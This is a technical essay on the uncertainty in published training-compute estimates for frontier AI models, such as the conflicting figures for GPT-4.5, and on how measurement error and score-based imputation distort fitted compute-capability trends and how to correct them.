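It is possible to check both figures against the hardware. In a breakdown of OpenAI's spending on cloud computing, Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. The size of the cluster comes from satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona, and from a third party's estimate. With the H100's 16-bit peak speed and utilisation of 30% to 50%, the lowest and highest products are

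40,000 × 90 days × 86,400 seconds per day × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 0.3 = 9.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

100,000 × 165 days × 86,400 seconds per day × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 0.5 = 7.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The geometric midpoint of the range is 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. As with GPT-4, combining the errors gives a narrower range than multiplying the extremes. Epoch AI gives the 10th and 90th percentiles for the number of chips and the number of days, so each of those ranges is an 80% interval. If the utilisation range is a 90% interval and the errors are independent, the combined 90% interval is 1.2 to 5.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a factor of 2.1 on either side of the midpoint.

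Both published figures fall outside the range of these products. Epoch AI's recorded value is a quarter of the middle estimate and below the lowest product. The MIT figure is about 16 times the middle estimate and nearly six times the highest product. If OpenAI had used an 8-bit number format, the highest product would double to 1.4 × 10²⁷, which is still only about a third of the MIT figure.

The cost makes the MIT figure look even less plausible. At $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation, 4.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP would cost about $5.6 billion, which is more than Epoch AI's estimate of about $5 billion for all of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. The run would also have needed more chips than OpenAI appears to have had. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take at least 200,000 GPUs, so four times as much compute in the same period would take at least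 800,000. He estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 in total, even after GPT-4.5 had finished training.

The MIT figure is almost certainly too high, and a likely reason is the parameter count. The *Models Table* lists 4.5 trillion parameters for GPT-4.5, and its policy for mixture-of-experts models is to give the total, whereas the formula needs the active number. OpenAI has not said whether GPT-4.5 is such a model, but GPT-4 reportedly was. Fortune reports estimates of up to 1.8 trillion for GPT-4's total, and the Interconnects newsletter post *GPT-4.5* puts GPT-4's active count at about 200 billion. Dividing the MIT figure by the resulting ratio of nine gives 4.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is inside the hardware range.

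This explanation depends on rumours about a different model, so it is only plausible. The token count may be wrong too. If Mertens and colleagues used 4,500 billion parameters, their total implies about 150 trillion training tokens, more than nine times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

Epoch AI's lower figure, 6.4 × 10²⁵, has a different weakness, which is that it was probably inferred from benchmark scores. The list groups GPT-4.5 with four other models whose compute Epoch AI estimated that way. When it estimated OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI used the training cluster and the duration of training instead, because it had more evidence about them than about the number of operations.

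Cost figures in a later Epoch AI article also suggest a higher estimate. Epoch uses around $200 million for GPT-4.5's pretraining in the main text, but in a note it expects the cost of training to be slightly below Grok 4's $500 million. At the same chip price and utilisation as before, $200 million buys 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million buys 3.6 × 10²⁶. Epoch also produced the hardware estimate, so the cost figures don't independently support it.

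The best supported of the available estimates is therefore 2 to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It could still be wrong, because satellite images can show the size of a data centre but not how many of its chips worked on one model or for how long.

### Are the intervals calibrated?

A set of 90% intervals is calibrated if about 90% of them contain the true value. One can test this by collecting old estimates for models whose developers later published the compute, and counting how many of the intervals contain the published figure. There seems to be no published test of this kind for Epoch AI's grades. Developers of the largest closed models rarely disclose their compute later, so such a test could cover few of the estimates that most need checking.

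In the best-known statement about accuracy, from 2022, Sevilla and colleagues expected most of their estimates to be right within a factor of about two. They based this on comparing two estimation methods for a few papers. To carry the uncertainty into their growth trends, they repeatedly multiplied each estimate by a random number between ½ and 2, drawn evenly on a logarithmic scale. This gives a σ of 0.17, much smaller than even the Confident grade's 0.29.

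Under the current grades, "most within a factor of two" is true only of Confident records. About 70% of them should be that close to the truth, compared with 38% of Likely records and 26% of Speculative ones. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the 2022 claim, because the 2022 dataset relied heavily on academic publications and, as Sevilla and colleagues noted, had less information on closed commercial systems. But it would be a mistake to quote their factor of two for a closed frontier model today.

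Sevilla and colleagues also mention that they had seen few suggested corrections since making the dataset public. This is mildly reassuring for published models, because anyone can redo the calculation, but it means very little for closed models, because the people who know the right answer work for the developer.

The Confident grade, which allows for a factor of three, looks wide enough for well-documented models. The two methods in Erben and colleagues' comparison differed by a factor of only about 1.4 on average.

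Estimates for closed models are harder to judge. When Epoch AI's analysts study one closely, they often give a much narrower range than a factor of ten. For GPT-4o, they give 10th and 90th percentiles of 1 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Widened from an 80% to a 90% interval, this range is a factor of 2.8 either way. The range for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a factor of 3, and the inputs for GPT-4.5 imply 2.1. All three models are rated Low-precision on the list. The video model Sora Turbo is an exception, with 10th and 90th percentiles of 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP, or a factor of about 19 either way at the 90% level.

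Perhaps the analysts know more about these models than a general grade can express. However, people who estimate ranges from partial information often make them too narrow, and GPT-4.5 gives some reason to suspect that here. Two estimates of its training compute from the same organisation differ by a factor of four, so at least one must be off by a factor of two or more, and the recorded value is outside the range that the hardware implies.

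Without a proper test, a σ of about 0.3 seems reasonable for a closed model with a credible report about its hardware, and about 0.6 for one without. The Speculative σ of 0.91 is better suited to records where the estimator has little more than the developer's name and the year. Errors of this size do happen. The MIT figure for GPT-4.5, in a dataset that researchers used for a published analysis, is about 1.2 orders of magnitude above the best hardware estimate.

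### Errors that many estimates share

Each interval describes the estimate for one model, so it doesn't show whether errors for different models are related, and they often are.

An assumed utilisation rate can introduce the same error into many estimates. In *Estimating training compute of Deep Learning models*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues recommend assuming 30% for large language models and 40% for other models, though they are uncertain which rate is best. If an estimator uses 30% for fifty language models whose true average is 40%, the estimates will be a quarter too low on average, and comparing the records with one another will not reveal the error.

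An error in the unconfirmed leak about one OpenAI cluster could spread in the same way, affecting estimates for models from three companies. Inflection AI said that Inflection-2.5 used 40% of GPT-4's compute, so Epoch AI multiplied its GPT-4 estimate, which relies on the leak, by 0.4 and got 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It then raised the number to 1.0 × 10²⁵, assuming that the model took at least as much compute as the weaker Inflection-2. If GPT-4 really took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the figure for Inflection-2.5 should be 1.6 × 10²⁵. GPT-4 is also a reference point for Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is in turn a reference point for Claude Opus 4.

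Copying can also turn one error into several. Mertens and colleagues found dataset sizes, in tokens, for 211 base models, which other developers had adapted to make many of the models in the collection. These base models account for 770 entries on the leaderboard that supplied most of the data, so each token count, along with any mistake in it, appears between three and four times on average.

A little algebra shows why this matters. Write the error for model i, in orders of magnitude, as

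eᵢ = s + uᵢ,

where s is the part that all the models share and uᵢ is the part that belongs to model i alone. If the two parts are independent, the average error over n models has variance

σ²(s) + σ²(u) ÷ n.

If 20 estimates each have the Likely σ of 0.61 and their errors are all independent, the standard deviation of their average is 0.14, or a factor of 1.4. If the estimates share half of their error variance, it is 0.44, or a factor of 2.8, and adding more models can't bring it below 0.43.

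Shared errors also make calibration harder to check. If ten estimates depend on one rumour, their intervals will tend to contain or miss the true values together, so testing all ten may reveal little more than testing one.

Errors cancel in a comparison of two models only if they are common to both. Inflection-2.5's compute relative to GPT-4 is known from the developer's remark, even though both totals are uncertain. Epoch AI can similarly say that GPT-4.5 very likely used more compute than GPT-5 while admitting that the exact numbers are uncertain. But if a tracker assumes 40% utilisation for both models when one developer achieved 30% and the other 50%, the errors won't cancel.

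### Models without an estimate

Eight models on Epoch AI's list have no compute estimate, and therefore no error bar: GPT-4.1, o1, o3, Gemini 2.0 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Sora, Veo 2 and Veo 3. Three of these, o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, use extra computation to work through a problem before answering, so their benchmark scores are a poor guide to training compute. Sora and the Veo models generate video, and no standard benchmarks exist for comparing them. Epoch AI includes these video models because their output seems better than that of a Meta model trained with slightly under 10²⁵ FLOP, and because their developers have more computing resources.

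Some of these cases have at least a rough limit. Epoch AI says that o3 used less than three times GPT-4's compute, which would put o3 below about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. These comparisons are evidently approximate, because Epoch AI says in the same passage that Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute, while the figures on the list give a ratio of 2.5.

Even less is public about the closed models of 2026. The mid-2025 list includes none of them, and most of what is available elsewhere is guesses at parameter counts. In June 2026, the *Models Table* listed 10 trillion parameters for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, 3 trillion for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 500 billion for xAI's Grok 4.3. It listed xAI's previous models at 3 trillion up to Grok 4.1 and 500 billion from Grok 4.2, a sixfold drop between consecutive releases.

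Suppose the estimate of 10,000 billion parameters for Claude Mythos Preview is right and the model is a mixture of experts. If between a twentieth and a fifth of the parameters are active, and Anthropic trained it on 15 to 150 trillion tokens, 6ND gives 4.5 × 10²⁵ to 1.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is a 40-fold range, before allowing for error in the parameter count or for training after pretraining.

The gaps also affect counts of large models. Epoch AI extrapolates earlier trends to project around 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027. The projection is based only on publicly announced models whose compute Epoch AI can estimate. If developers train that many but reveal too little to estimate their compute, the recorded count will be lower than the true one.

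## What does error in the compute figure do to the fitted line?

Random error in the compute figures usually makes a compute–capability line too flat. The error shifts points left or right on the chart without changing their scores. Some points are at the far right because their compute was overestimated, and those models score worse than models that really used that much. Some at the far left were underestimated, and they score better than models that really used that little. The fitted line is therefore too low on the right and too high on the left.

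### How the slope shrinks

Let x be the true base-10 logarithm of a model's training compute, w the recorded logarithm, and y the log-odds of the model's benchmark score. Suppose that

w = x + u

y = α + βx + e.

Here u is the error in the compute figure, and e is everything else that affects the score, such as cleaner training data. The error u is called classical if it averages zero and is independent of both x and e.

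A researcher has only the recorded figures, so the regression slope is the covariance of w and y divided by the variance of w. The covariance is βσ²(x), just as it would be without error, because u has no connection with the score. But the variance of w is σ²(x) + σ²(u), which is too large. With enough models, the slope approaches

βσ²(x) ÷ [σ²(x) + σ²(u)] = λβ.

The fraction λ, called the reliability ratio, is the share of the variance in the recorded values that comes from true differences. Any classical error makes λ less than 1 and pulls the slope towards zero, an effect called attenuation. In *Mismeasured Variables in Econometric Analysis*, Jerry Hausman (2001) calls this the "Iron Law of Econometrics" because estimates are usually smaller than expected.

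For example, suppose true compute has a standard deviation of 0.95 orders of magnitude across the models, and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.61, which corresponds to Epoch AI's Likely grade. Then λ is 0.71, and a true slope of 0.50 appears as 0.35. Ten times as much compute would seem to raise a score from 50% to 59%, when the true rise is to 62%.

Adding more models doesn't correct the slope. Ting (2024), in *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values*, derives the same formula for astronomical data and points out that the number of observations doesn't appear in it. A bigger sample only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong slope. Suppose the other influences on the scores have a standard deviation of 0.4 in log-odds. With 20 models, a typical 95% confidence interval for the slope would run from about 0.16 to 0.55, which includes the true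 value of 0.50. With 200 models, it would run from about 0.30 to 0.41 and exclude the true value.

Error in the benchmark scores is less of a problem for the slope. If it is independent of compute, it simply becomes part of e, which makes the slope less precise but doesn't bias it. The correlation suffers from both errors:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(λₓλᵧ)

In this formula, λₓ is the reliability ratio of the compute figures and λᵧ is that of the scores. Errors in the compute figures and scores don't affect the covariance, but each kind of error increases one of the two standard deviations by which the covariance is divided. If λₓ is 0.71 and λᵧ is 0.90, a true R² of 0.90 would appear as 0.58.

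### The same error in a narrower range

The reliability ratio λ depends on the size of the error relative to the spread of true compute, so an error that barely affects the fit for one group of models can badly distort it for another. The table gives λ for the error sizes corresponding to Epoch AI's three grades.

| Grade | Error, in orders of magnitude | λ with a true spread of 0.95 | λ with a true spread of 0.4 |
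|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.29 | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Likely | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.30 |
| Speculative | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.16 |

The spreads are standard deviations. Models distributed evenly on the log scale from 5 × 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP have a spread of about 0.95. A spread of 0.4 corresponds to an even distribution over a factor of about 24, which is closer to the range in a comparison of leading models only.

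A narrow range of compute lowers the correlation even without error, and error lowers it further. With a true slope of 0.50 and the same 0.4 of other scatter, exact compute figures would give an R² of 0.59 in the wide group and 0.20 in the narrow one. Likely-grade error would reduce these to 0.41 and 0.06. Someone looking only at leading models would see almost no relation between compute and capability, even though each tenfold increase in compute adds as much capability as it does in the wide group. A weak correlation among leading models is therefore poor evidence that compute has stopped mattering.

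Researchers often narrow the range unintentionally by dropping models whose compute is unknown, many of which are among the largest. Dropping every model above 10²⁵ FLOP from the wide group would reduce the spread from 0.95 to 0.66 and λ for Likely-grade error from 0.71 to 0.54.

This problem arises when a model's inclusion in the sample depends on its true compute, or on something closely related such as the developer's secrecy. If inclusion depends on the recorded figure instead, and the true values and errors are both normally distributed, the attenuated line has the same slope at every recorded value. Keeping only models recorded above 10²⁵ FLOP then lowers R² but doesn't flatten the slope any further.

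Most real datasets mix good and bad estimates, so for ordinary regression the σ²(u) in the formula is the average error variance. If 60% of records in the wide group have Confident-grade errors, 30% Likely-grade and 10% Speculative-grade, the average variance is 0.245 and λ is 0.79. The Speculative tenth of the sample contributes about a third of the error variance.

### When error doesn't flatten the line

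In Berkson error, the true value scatters around the recorded one:

x = w + u

Now u is independent of w instead of x. Substituting this into the equation for the score gives

y = α + βw + (βu + e).

The bracketed term is unrelated to w, so the fitted slope is still β on average. The error only adds scatter, with variance β²σ²(u). In the running example, this raises the standard deviation around the line from 0.40 to 0.50, which lowers R² and makes the fitted slope less precise.

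Berkson error typically arises when researchers assign many individuals the average of their group. *Shared Dosimetry Error in Epidemiological Dose-Response Analyses* gives the example of islands contaminated after a nuclear accident, where researchers have good measurements of the radiation on each island but not of each inhabitant's dose. *Measurement error in time-series analysis* describes a similar case in which researchers assigned people with no radon measurement the average for their area.

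When a tracker assumes 30% utilisation for every language model, the true rates scatter around that figure, so this part of the error is Berkson as long as utilisation isn't related to the rest of the estimate. It is related if larger clusters are less efficient. The error in a leaked chip count is probably closer to classical, because the leak is a noisy reading of a true number.

When one parameter guess is used for several releases, as in the *Models Table* for the GPT-5 line, the records can contain both Berkson and classical error. If the releases differ, their true values scatter around the guess, which is Berkson error. If the guess is also wrong for the whole line, the records share one classical error.

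A careful best guess can produce Berkson error too. Hyslop and Imbens (2001), in *Bias from Classical and Other Forms of Measurement Error*, consider data in which each recorded value is the best possible prediction of the truth from the available information. The error is then uncorrelated with the recorded value, and using these predictions in place of the true values doesn't bias the slope.

This affects how to read Epoch AI's grades, which describe how far the true value is likely to be from the recorded one. Taken literally, they describe Berkson error, which wouldn't cause the losses in the table above. But the error is Berkson only if the estimator allows for the fact that an unusually high result is more likely to be too high than too low, and pulls it towards what is typical for similar models. Multiplying chips, time, peak speed and an assumed utilisation doesn't make that adjustment.

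The real errors are probably a mixture of classical and Berkson error. If half of the Likely-grade error variance were classical and half Berkson, λ in the wide group would be 0.79 instead of 0.71. The table shows the attenuation that would occur if all the error were classical.

### Errors that are shared or depend on scale

If every figure in a dataset is a quarter too low, all the points move left by 0.125 orders of magnitude, which changes the fitted line's intercept but not its slope. An error shared by all the models therefore doesn't affect the estimate of how much capability another order of magnitude of compute adds, but it does affect the capability predicted for a particular number of FLOP.

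An error shared by all of one developer's models moves that developer's points together. If there are many developers, the average attenuation is about the same as with independent errors, but the usual standard error understates the uncertainty in the slope. Twenty models from four developers may contain only four independent errors, but the usual standard error is calculated as if there were twenty. Researchers can partly correct for this by grouping the models by developer when they calculate standard errors, though this works poorly with only four groups.

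Some errors also change with the size of the model. Trackers may leave out reinforcement learning or synthetic data, for example, and this would understate compute most for recent large models if those use the techniques most heavily. Keogh and White (2014), in *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology*, represent this kind of error with a multiplier on the true value. If the recorded logarithm rises by k for each true order of magnitude, the slope approaches

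βkσ²(x) ÷ [k²σ²(x) + σ²(u)].

When k is 0.8, the spread is 0.95 and the random error is Confident-grade, the fitted slope is 9% too steep. Random error usually flattens the slope, but a given published slope may not be too low.

Error can also change the shape of a relation. Keogh and White note that classical error makes a curve look straighter. If the true values and errors are normally distributed, the coefficient on a squared term is multiplied by λ², so a λ of 0.71 would halve the curvature. But if the largest models have the worst estimates, a straight relation can seem to level off at the right-hand end, which a forecaster could mistake for diminishing returns to compute.

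### Adding release date or developer

Newer models tend to use more compute and also benefit from better methods. To separate the two influences, researchers often add the release date t to the regression:

y = α + βx + γt + e

Here β is the effect of a tenfold increase in compute, and γ is the effect of a year of other progress. Release dates are public and nearly exact, so nearly all the measurement error is in compute.

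The coefficient on compute now depends only on differences in compute that the date doesn't already predict. If r is the correlation between true compute and date, the variance of those differences is σ²(x)(1 − r²). The error keeps its full variance. The reliability ratio therefore falls to

λ′ = σ²(x)(1 − r²) ÷ [σ²(x)(1 − r²) + σ²(u)].

For Likely-grade error and a spread of 0.95, λ′ falls as the correlation between compute and date rises. It is 0.71 when they are uncorrelated, 0.65 at a correlation of 0.5, 0.55 at 0.7, and 0.32 at 0.9.

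The effect that disappears from compute doesn't vanish. Pei, Pischke and Schwandt (2019), in *Poorly Measured Confounders are More Useful on the Left*, give the formula for where it goes. They were concerned with studies of schooling and wages, in which economists try to control for ability but have only a rough measure of it. Here, compute plays the part of ability. If true compute grows by δ orders of magnitude a year, the coefficient on release date approaches

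γ + βδ(1 − λ′).

Suppose β is 0.50, γ is 0.20 and compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year. The log-odds then rise by 0.45 a year, and compute contributes 0.25 of that, or 56%. If the correlation between compute and date is 0.7, Likely-grade error changes the estimates as follows.

| | True value | Estimate with error |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of an order of magnitude of compute | 0.50 | 0.28 |
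| Effect of a year of other progress | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Total gain per year | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Share of the yearly gain due to compute | 56% | 31% |

The total is right, so nothing about the overall trend would warn a researcher that the split is wrong.

The problem gets worse if the researcher converts other progress into an equivalent amount of compute by dividing the date coefficient by the compute coefficient. The true coefficients give 0.20 ÷ 0.50, or 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, so a year of other progress is equivalent to multiplying compute by 2.5. The estimated coefficients give 1.13 orders of magnitude, which is a factor of 13. Error makes the date coefficient too large and the compute coefficient too small, and converting orders of magnitude to a multiple magnifies the discrepancy.

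Abel (2018), in *Classical Measurement Error with Several Regressors*, calls this transfer weight shifting. It can make a variable with no effect appear to have one. If γ were zero in the example, release date would still get a coefficient of 0.11 a year, and with enough models that would be statistically significant. Abel also proves that even an irrelevant variable uncorrelated with compute can pick up some of the effect if it is correlated with another irrelevant variable that is correlated with compute.

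The effect of error is harder to predict when two regressors contain it. Some researchers, for example, enter parameters and training tokens separately, and for closed models both are guesses. The coefficients can then be biased in either direction, even if all the errors are classical.

Adding a separate intercept for each developer has a similar effect to adding a date. The slope comes only from comparing models by the same developer, which removes general differences in efficiency between developers. But compute usually varies less among one developer's models than among models in general. Griliches and Hausman warn in *Errors in Variables in Panel Data* that measurement error becomes relatively more important in such comparisons.

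A separate intercept for each developer absorbs any error common to all of that developer's models, so shared errors do not attenuate the slope. Suppose the spread within developers is 0.5 and the errors are Likely-grade. Then λ is 0.40 if the errors are all independent and 0.57 if half of the error variance is shared within developers, compared with 0.71 for the pooled fit. Separate intercepts reduce attenuation relative to the pooled fit only if more than about 72% of the error variance is shared. They may still be worth including if developers differ greatly in efficiency.

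### When the flattened line is the right one

For forecasting, the attenuated line predicts a new model's score better than a line with the true slope, provided that the model comes from the same population and its compute figure has the same kind of error.

Suppose the average recorded value is 10²⁴ FLOP, λ is 0.71 and the true line is the one from the five invented models, 0.09 + 0.50 × (x − 24). A tracker records a new model at 10²⁶. Models recorded at that level have an average true logarithm of 24 + 0.71 × 2, or 25.42, because the compute of some of them was overestimated. The true line at 25.42 gives log-odds of 0.80, or a score of 69%. The attenuated line also gives 0.80 when applied to the recorded 26. Applying the true line to the recorded figure would give 1.09, or 75%, which is too high on average.

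Ting treats the same flattening as a fault because it makes predictions too moderate for objects with extreme true values. Both views are correct. A model that really used 10²⁶ FLOP will score 75% on average, and the attenuated line will predict only 69%. But a forecaster who has only the tracker's figure can't tell that model from those whose compute was overestimated.

The exception is narrow. A developer planning its own run of 10²⁶ FLOP knows the compute and should use the true line. So should anyone estimating the effect of a tenfold increase in a developer's compute. If the new model comes from a period when companies disclose less, the errors in its compute estimate will be larger than those in the sample, and even the attenuated line will be too steep.

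### Correcting the slope

The simplest check is to regress compute on the score, instead of the score on compute, and invert the slope. This requires no estimate of the error. Hausman notes that, under classical error, the ordinary slope is too low and the inverted slope too high, and that the ratio of the first to the second is R². For the five invented models, the ordinary slope is 0.50 and R² is 0.765, so the true slope should lie between 0.50 and 0.65, apart from sampling error. The upper limit is what the slope would be if all the scatter came from errors in compute and none from real differences in efficiency. With an R² of 0.06, as in the narrow group above, the check is useless because the upper limit is 17 times the lower one.

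If the error variance is known, researchers can remove the attenuation by dividing the slope by λ. They can make the same correction in the data by replacing each recorded value with the average true value for models with that recorded value, as in the calculation that turned 26 into 25.4. Statisticians call this regression calibration, and it in effect turns classical error into Berkson error. The correction is exact for a straight line fitted to log-odds, but dividing by λ is only approximate if the researcher models individual right and wrong answers. *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (2026) acknowledges this limitation for a similar correction.

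Dividing the slope by λ to correct it also divides its standard error by λ, so a λ of 0.30 makes the standard error 3.3 times as large. The corrected slope is also very sensitive to the assumed error. Suppose the recorded figures for a group of leading models have a standard deviation of 0.73. Assuming an error of 0.3 would raise the slope by a factor of 1.2, while assuming 0.6 would raise it by a factor of 3.1, and either could be right for closed models. If the recorded spread is smaller than the assumed error, the implied variance of true compute is negative, which means that the error is smaller than assumed or isn't classical.

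Deming regression fits a line that allows for error in both variables. It requires the ratio of the vertical variance to the error variance in compute. The vertical variance has to include real differences in efficiency, which are easy to omit, as well as error in the scores. For the five invented models, if the compute error is 0.61 and the total vertical scatter is 0.4, the Deming slope is 0.56. If the researcher counts only a benchmark error of 0.1, the slope rises to 0.64, because the method then treats nearly all the scatter as compute error.

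To correct the slope with simulation-extrapolation (SIMEX), the researcher adds random noise to the recorded figures, refits the line many times, and observes how the slope falls as the added variance increases. The researcher then extends that trend back to the point where the total error variance would be zero, which gives the corrected slope. Keogh, Shaw and colleagues (2020), in *STRATOS guidance document on measurement error and misclassification of variables*, describe SIMEX, alongside regression calibration, as one of the simpler methods.

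In the running example, the original slope is 0.35. Adding as much error variance as the data already contain lowers it to 0.27, and adding twice as much lowers it to 0.22. A quadratic curve through these three points, extended back to zero error variance, gives 0.46, which is much closer to the true 0.50 but still too low because the real trend isn't quadratic. SIMEX requires a good estimate of the error variance and a suitable curve, but it also works for complicated models that have no simple formula for the bias.

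Without the backward step, a researcher who randomly varies the compute figures within their error bars, refits the line and averages the results only adds a second layer of error. In the example, the average slope would be 0.27, which is further from the true slope than the uncorrected fit. Sevilla and colleagues used the same kind of random variation in 2022 to estimate growth trends, but it did not distort the slope in this way because compute was the outcome rather than the regressor.

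A second estimate of each model's compute can do without a known error variance. If w₁ and w₂ are estimates with independent classical errors, then

slope = Cov(w₂, y) ÷ Cov(w₂, w₁)

approaches β. Economists call w₂ an instrument. The two estimates also reveal the size of the error, since the variance of the difference between them is the sum of the two error variances. Erben and colleagues' comparison of operation counts with hardware estimates is almost ready-made for this. If both methods have independent normal errors of equal size, the average gap of a factor of 1.4 implies that each error is roughly 0.13 orders of magnitude, and λ is about 0.98 in the wide group and 0.91 in the narrow one. That applies only to well-documented models, though.

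Independent estimates are hard to find for closed models because two trackers may rely on the same leak. If the estimates share half of their Likely-grade error variance, the corrected slope in the wide group is still 17% too low. Release date is a poor substitute for a second estimate, even though it predicts compute, because newer models also score better for reasons other than compute.

Using an instrument can also create bias where there was none, as Hyslop and Imbens point out for Berkson errors, which arise when each figure is a best guess. If two analysts have independent evidence and each gives the best possible prediction, with an error of 0.61, ordinary regression on either analyst's figures would give the correct slope of 0.50. Using one set as an instrument for the other would give 0.85. The choice of remedy therefore depends on whether the errors are classical or Berkson, which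 usually nobody has tested.

A Bayesian model can include more of what is known about each record. It treats true compute as unknown and describes how it varies across models, how each recorded figure relates to it, and how the score depends on it. Errors can be small for Confident records, large for Speculative ones, and shared among models from one developer. Models with no estimate can stay in the analysis with a wide range of possible compute values, so the researcher doesn't have to drop the largest ones. Shaw, Gustafson and colleagues cover such methods in the second part of the STRATOS guidance.

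If compute, errors and scatter are all normally distributed, a researcher with only one compute figure per model cannot tell a steep slope with large errors from a shallow slope with small ones. The estimated slope then depends on the error sizes the researcher assumes, so it is important to repeat the analysis with different sizes and report how much the slope changes.

The last option is to refit the line using only well-documented models. This is easy to explain and requires no error model, but it needs enough such models across a wide enough range of compute. It also estimates a slightly different relationship if open developers turn compute into capability at a different rate from closed ones.

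The full and restricted fits can agree even when measurement error has flattened both. The mixed dataset described earlier has a spread of 0.95 and a λ of 0.79, which would give a slope of 0.39. If we keep only models below 10²⁵ FLOP and assume they all have Confident-grade errors, the errors are much smaller, but so is the spread. λ therefore rises only to 0.84, and the slope to 0.42. A researcher could easily conclude that the bad estimates made little difference, even though both slopes are well below the true value of 0.50.

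## What goes wrong when compute is inferred from benchmark scores?

When a developer reveals almost nothing about a model, Epoch AI may infer the model's training compute from its benchmark scores. This can produce a reasonable estimate, but the method assumes a relation between compute and scores, so the estimate can't be evidence for that relation. In a compute–capability fit, these estimates place models closer to the line than their true compute would. This is the opposite of classical error, which scatters the points and flattens the line.

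Seven of the 25 numerical estimates on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of the largest models come mainly from benchmark scores. They are the estimates for Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GLM-4-Plus, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and, apparently, GPT-4.5. Scores also contributed to the estimates for Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Mistral Large 2.

### Reading the curve backwards

Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a recorded compute of 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. To make an estimate like this, Epoch AI collects the model's scores on benchmarks such as MMLU and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, along with the scores of models whose compute it knows. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute. In its simplest form, the curve is a straight line in log-odds:

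log-odds = a + b log₁₀ C

Solving for compute gives

log₁₀ C = (log-odds − a) ÷ b.

For example, a score of 70% corresponds to 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP on the line for the five invented models. Each benchmark gives a somewhat different compute estimate for the same model, so Epoch AI takes the median.

The compute estimate is most sensitive to the benchmark score where the curve is flat. With a slope of 0.50, raising the score from 50% to 52% multiplies the estimate by 1.4, while raising it from 90% to 92% multiplies it by 3.1.

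The choice of reference models also matters. Epoch AI used only models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family, because it thought Claude 3.5 Sonnet and similar models were probably more efficient than Llama 3. This is sensible, but it makes the estimate depend on an assumption about Anthropic's efficiency. Some of the reference figures may also be uncertain. In its guide, Epoch AI gives Mistral Large as an example of a model with known compute, but it derived that figure from the cost of training and labels it Low-precision in its list.

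Epoch AI tested the method by removing models with known compute from the data one at a time, refitting the curves and estimating the removed model's compute.

| Model left out | Known compute (FLOP) | Estimate from scores (FLOP) | Estimate ÷ known |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 |
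| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 0.7 |

Over all the data, the average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. If the errors are normal on the log scale, this corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.43 orders of magnitude, between the values for Epoch AI's Confident and Likely grades. But the test covers only models with known compute, so it can't detect whether closed developers are generally more efficient than the reference models. If they are, compute estimates for their models will all tend to be too high.

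Epoch AI's last step is to consider any other evidence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train" and that no larger or more expensive model was involved in its training. At $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation, the estimated 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $50 million on H100s. His remark is consistent with that estimate, but equally consistent with half as much compute. When Epoch AI uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a reference point for Claude Opus 4, it gives a likely range for Sonnet of 1 to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which puts the recorded value near the top.

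Evidence like Amodei's remark is valuable because it doesn't depend on benchmark scores. In a statement that Willison (2025) posted on his blog, Anthropic also said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not be considered a 10²⁶ FLOP model.

### Why the fit looks too good

Suppose we add a sixth model, F, to the five invented ones. Its developer used 10²⁴ FLOP and kept the figure private. F scores 70%, although the line predicts 52% for that much compute. A tracker that uses the line to infer F's compute from its score will record 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 33 times the true figure.

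| | Without F | F at its true compute | F at its imputed compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| R² | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Predicted log-odds at 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| F's log-odds above the line | – | 0.63 | 0 |

With its true compute, F is far above the line and R² falls to 0.67. With the imputed compute, F is exactly on the line and R² rises to 0.79, so a model that should weaken the correlation strengthens it. The data also no longer show F's efficiency, because the tracker has recorded it as extra compute.

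F's true compute is in the middle of the range, so F doesn't affect the slope, but an efficient model at the high end of the range would. If F had really used 10²⁶ FLOP and scored 85%, fitting with its true compute would give a slope of 0.58. Imputing its compute from its score would give 2.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP and leave the slope at 0.50. In general, imputed points pull the fit towards the curve used to impute them, even if that curve is wrong.

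The algebra shows how this differs from classical error. In the model of the last section, a score is y = α + βx + e, where x is the logarithm of true compute and e includes the model's efficiency. If the tracker knows the line exactly, the imputed value is

w = (y − α) ÷ β = x + e ÷ β.

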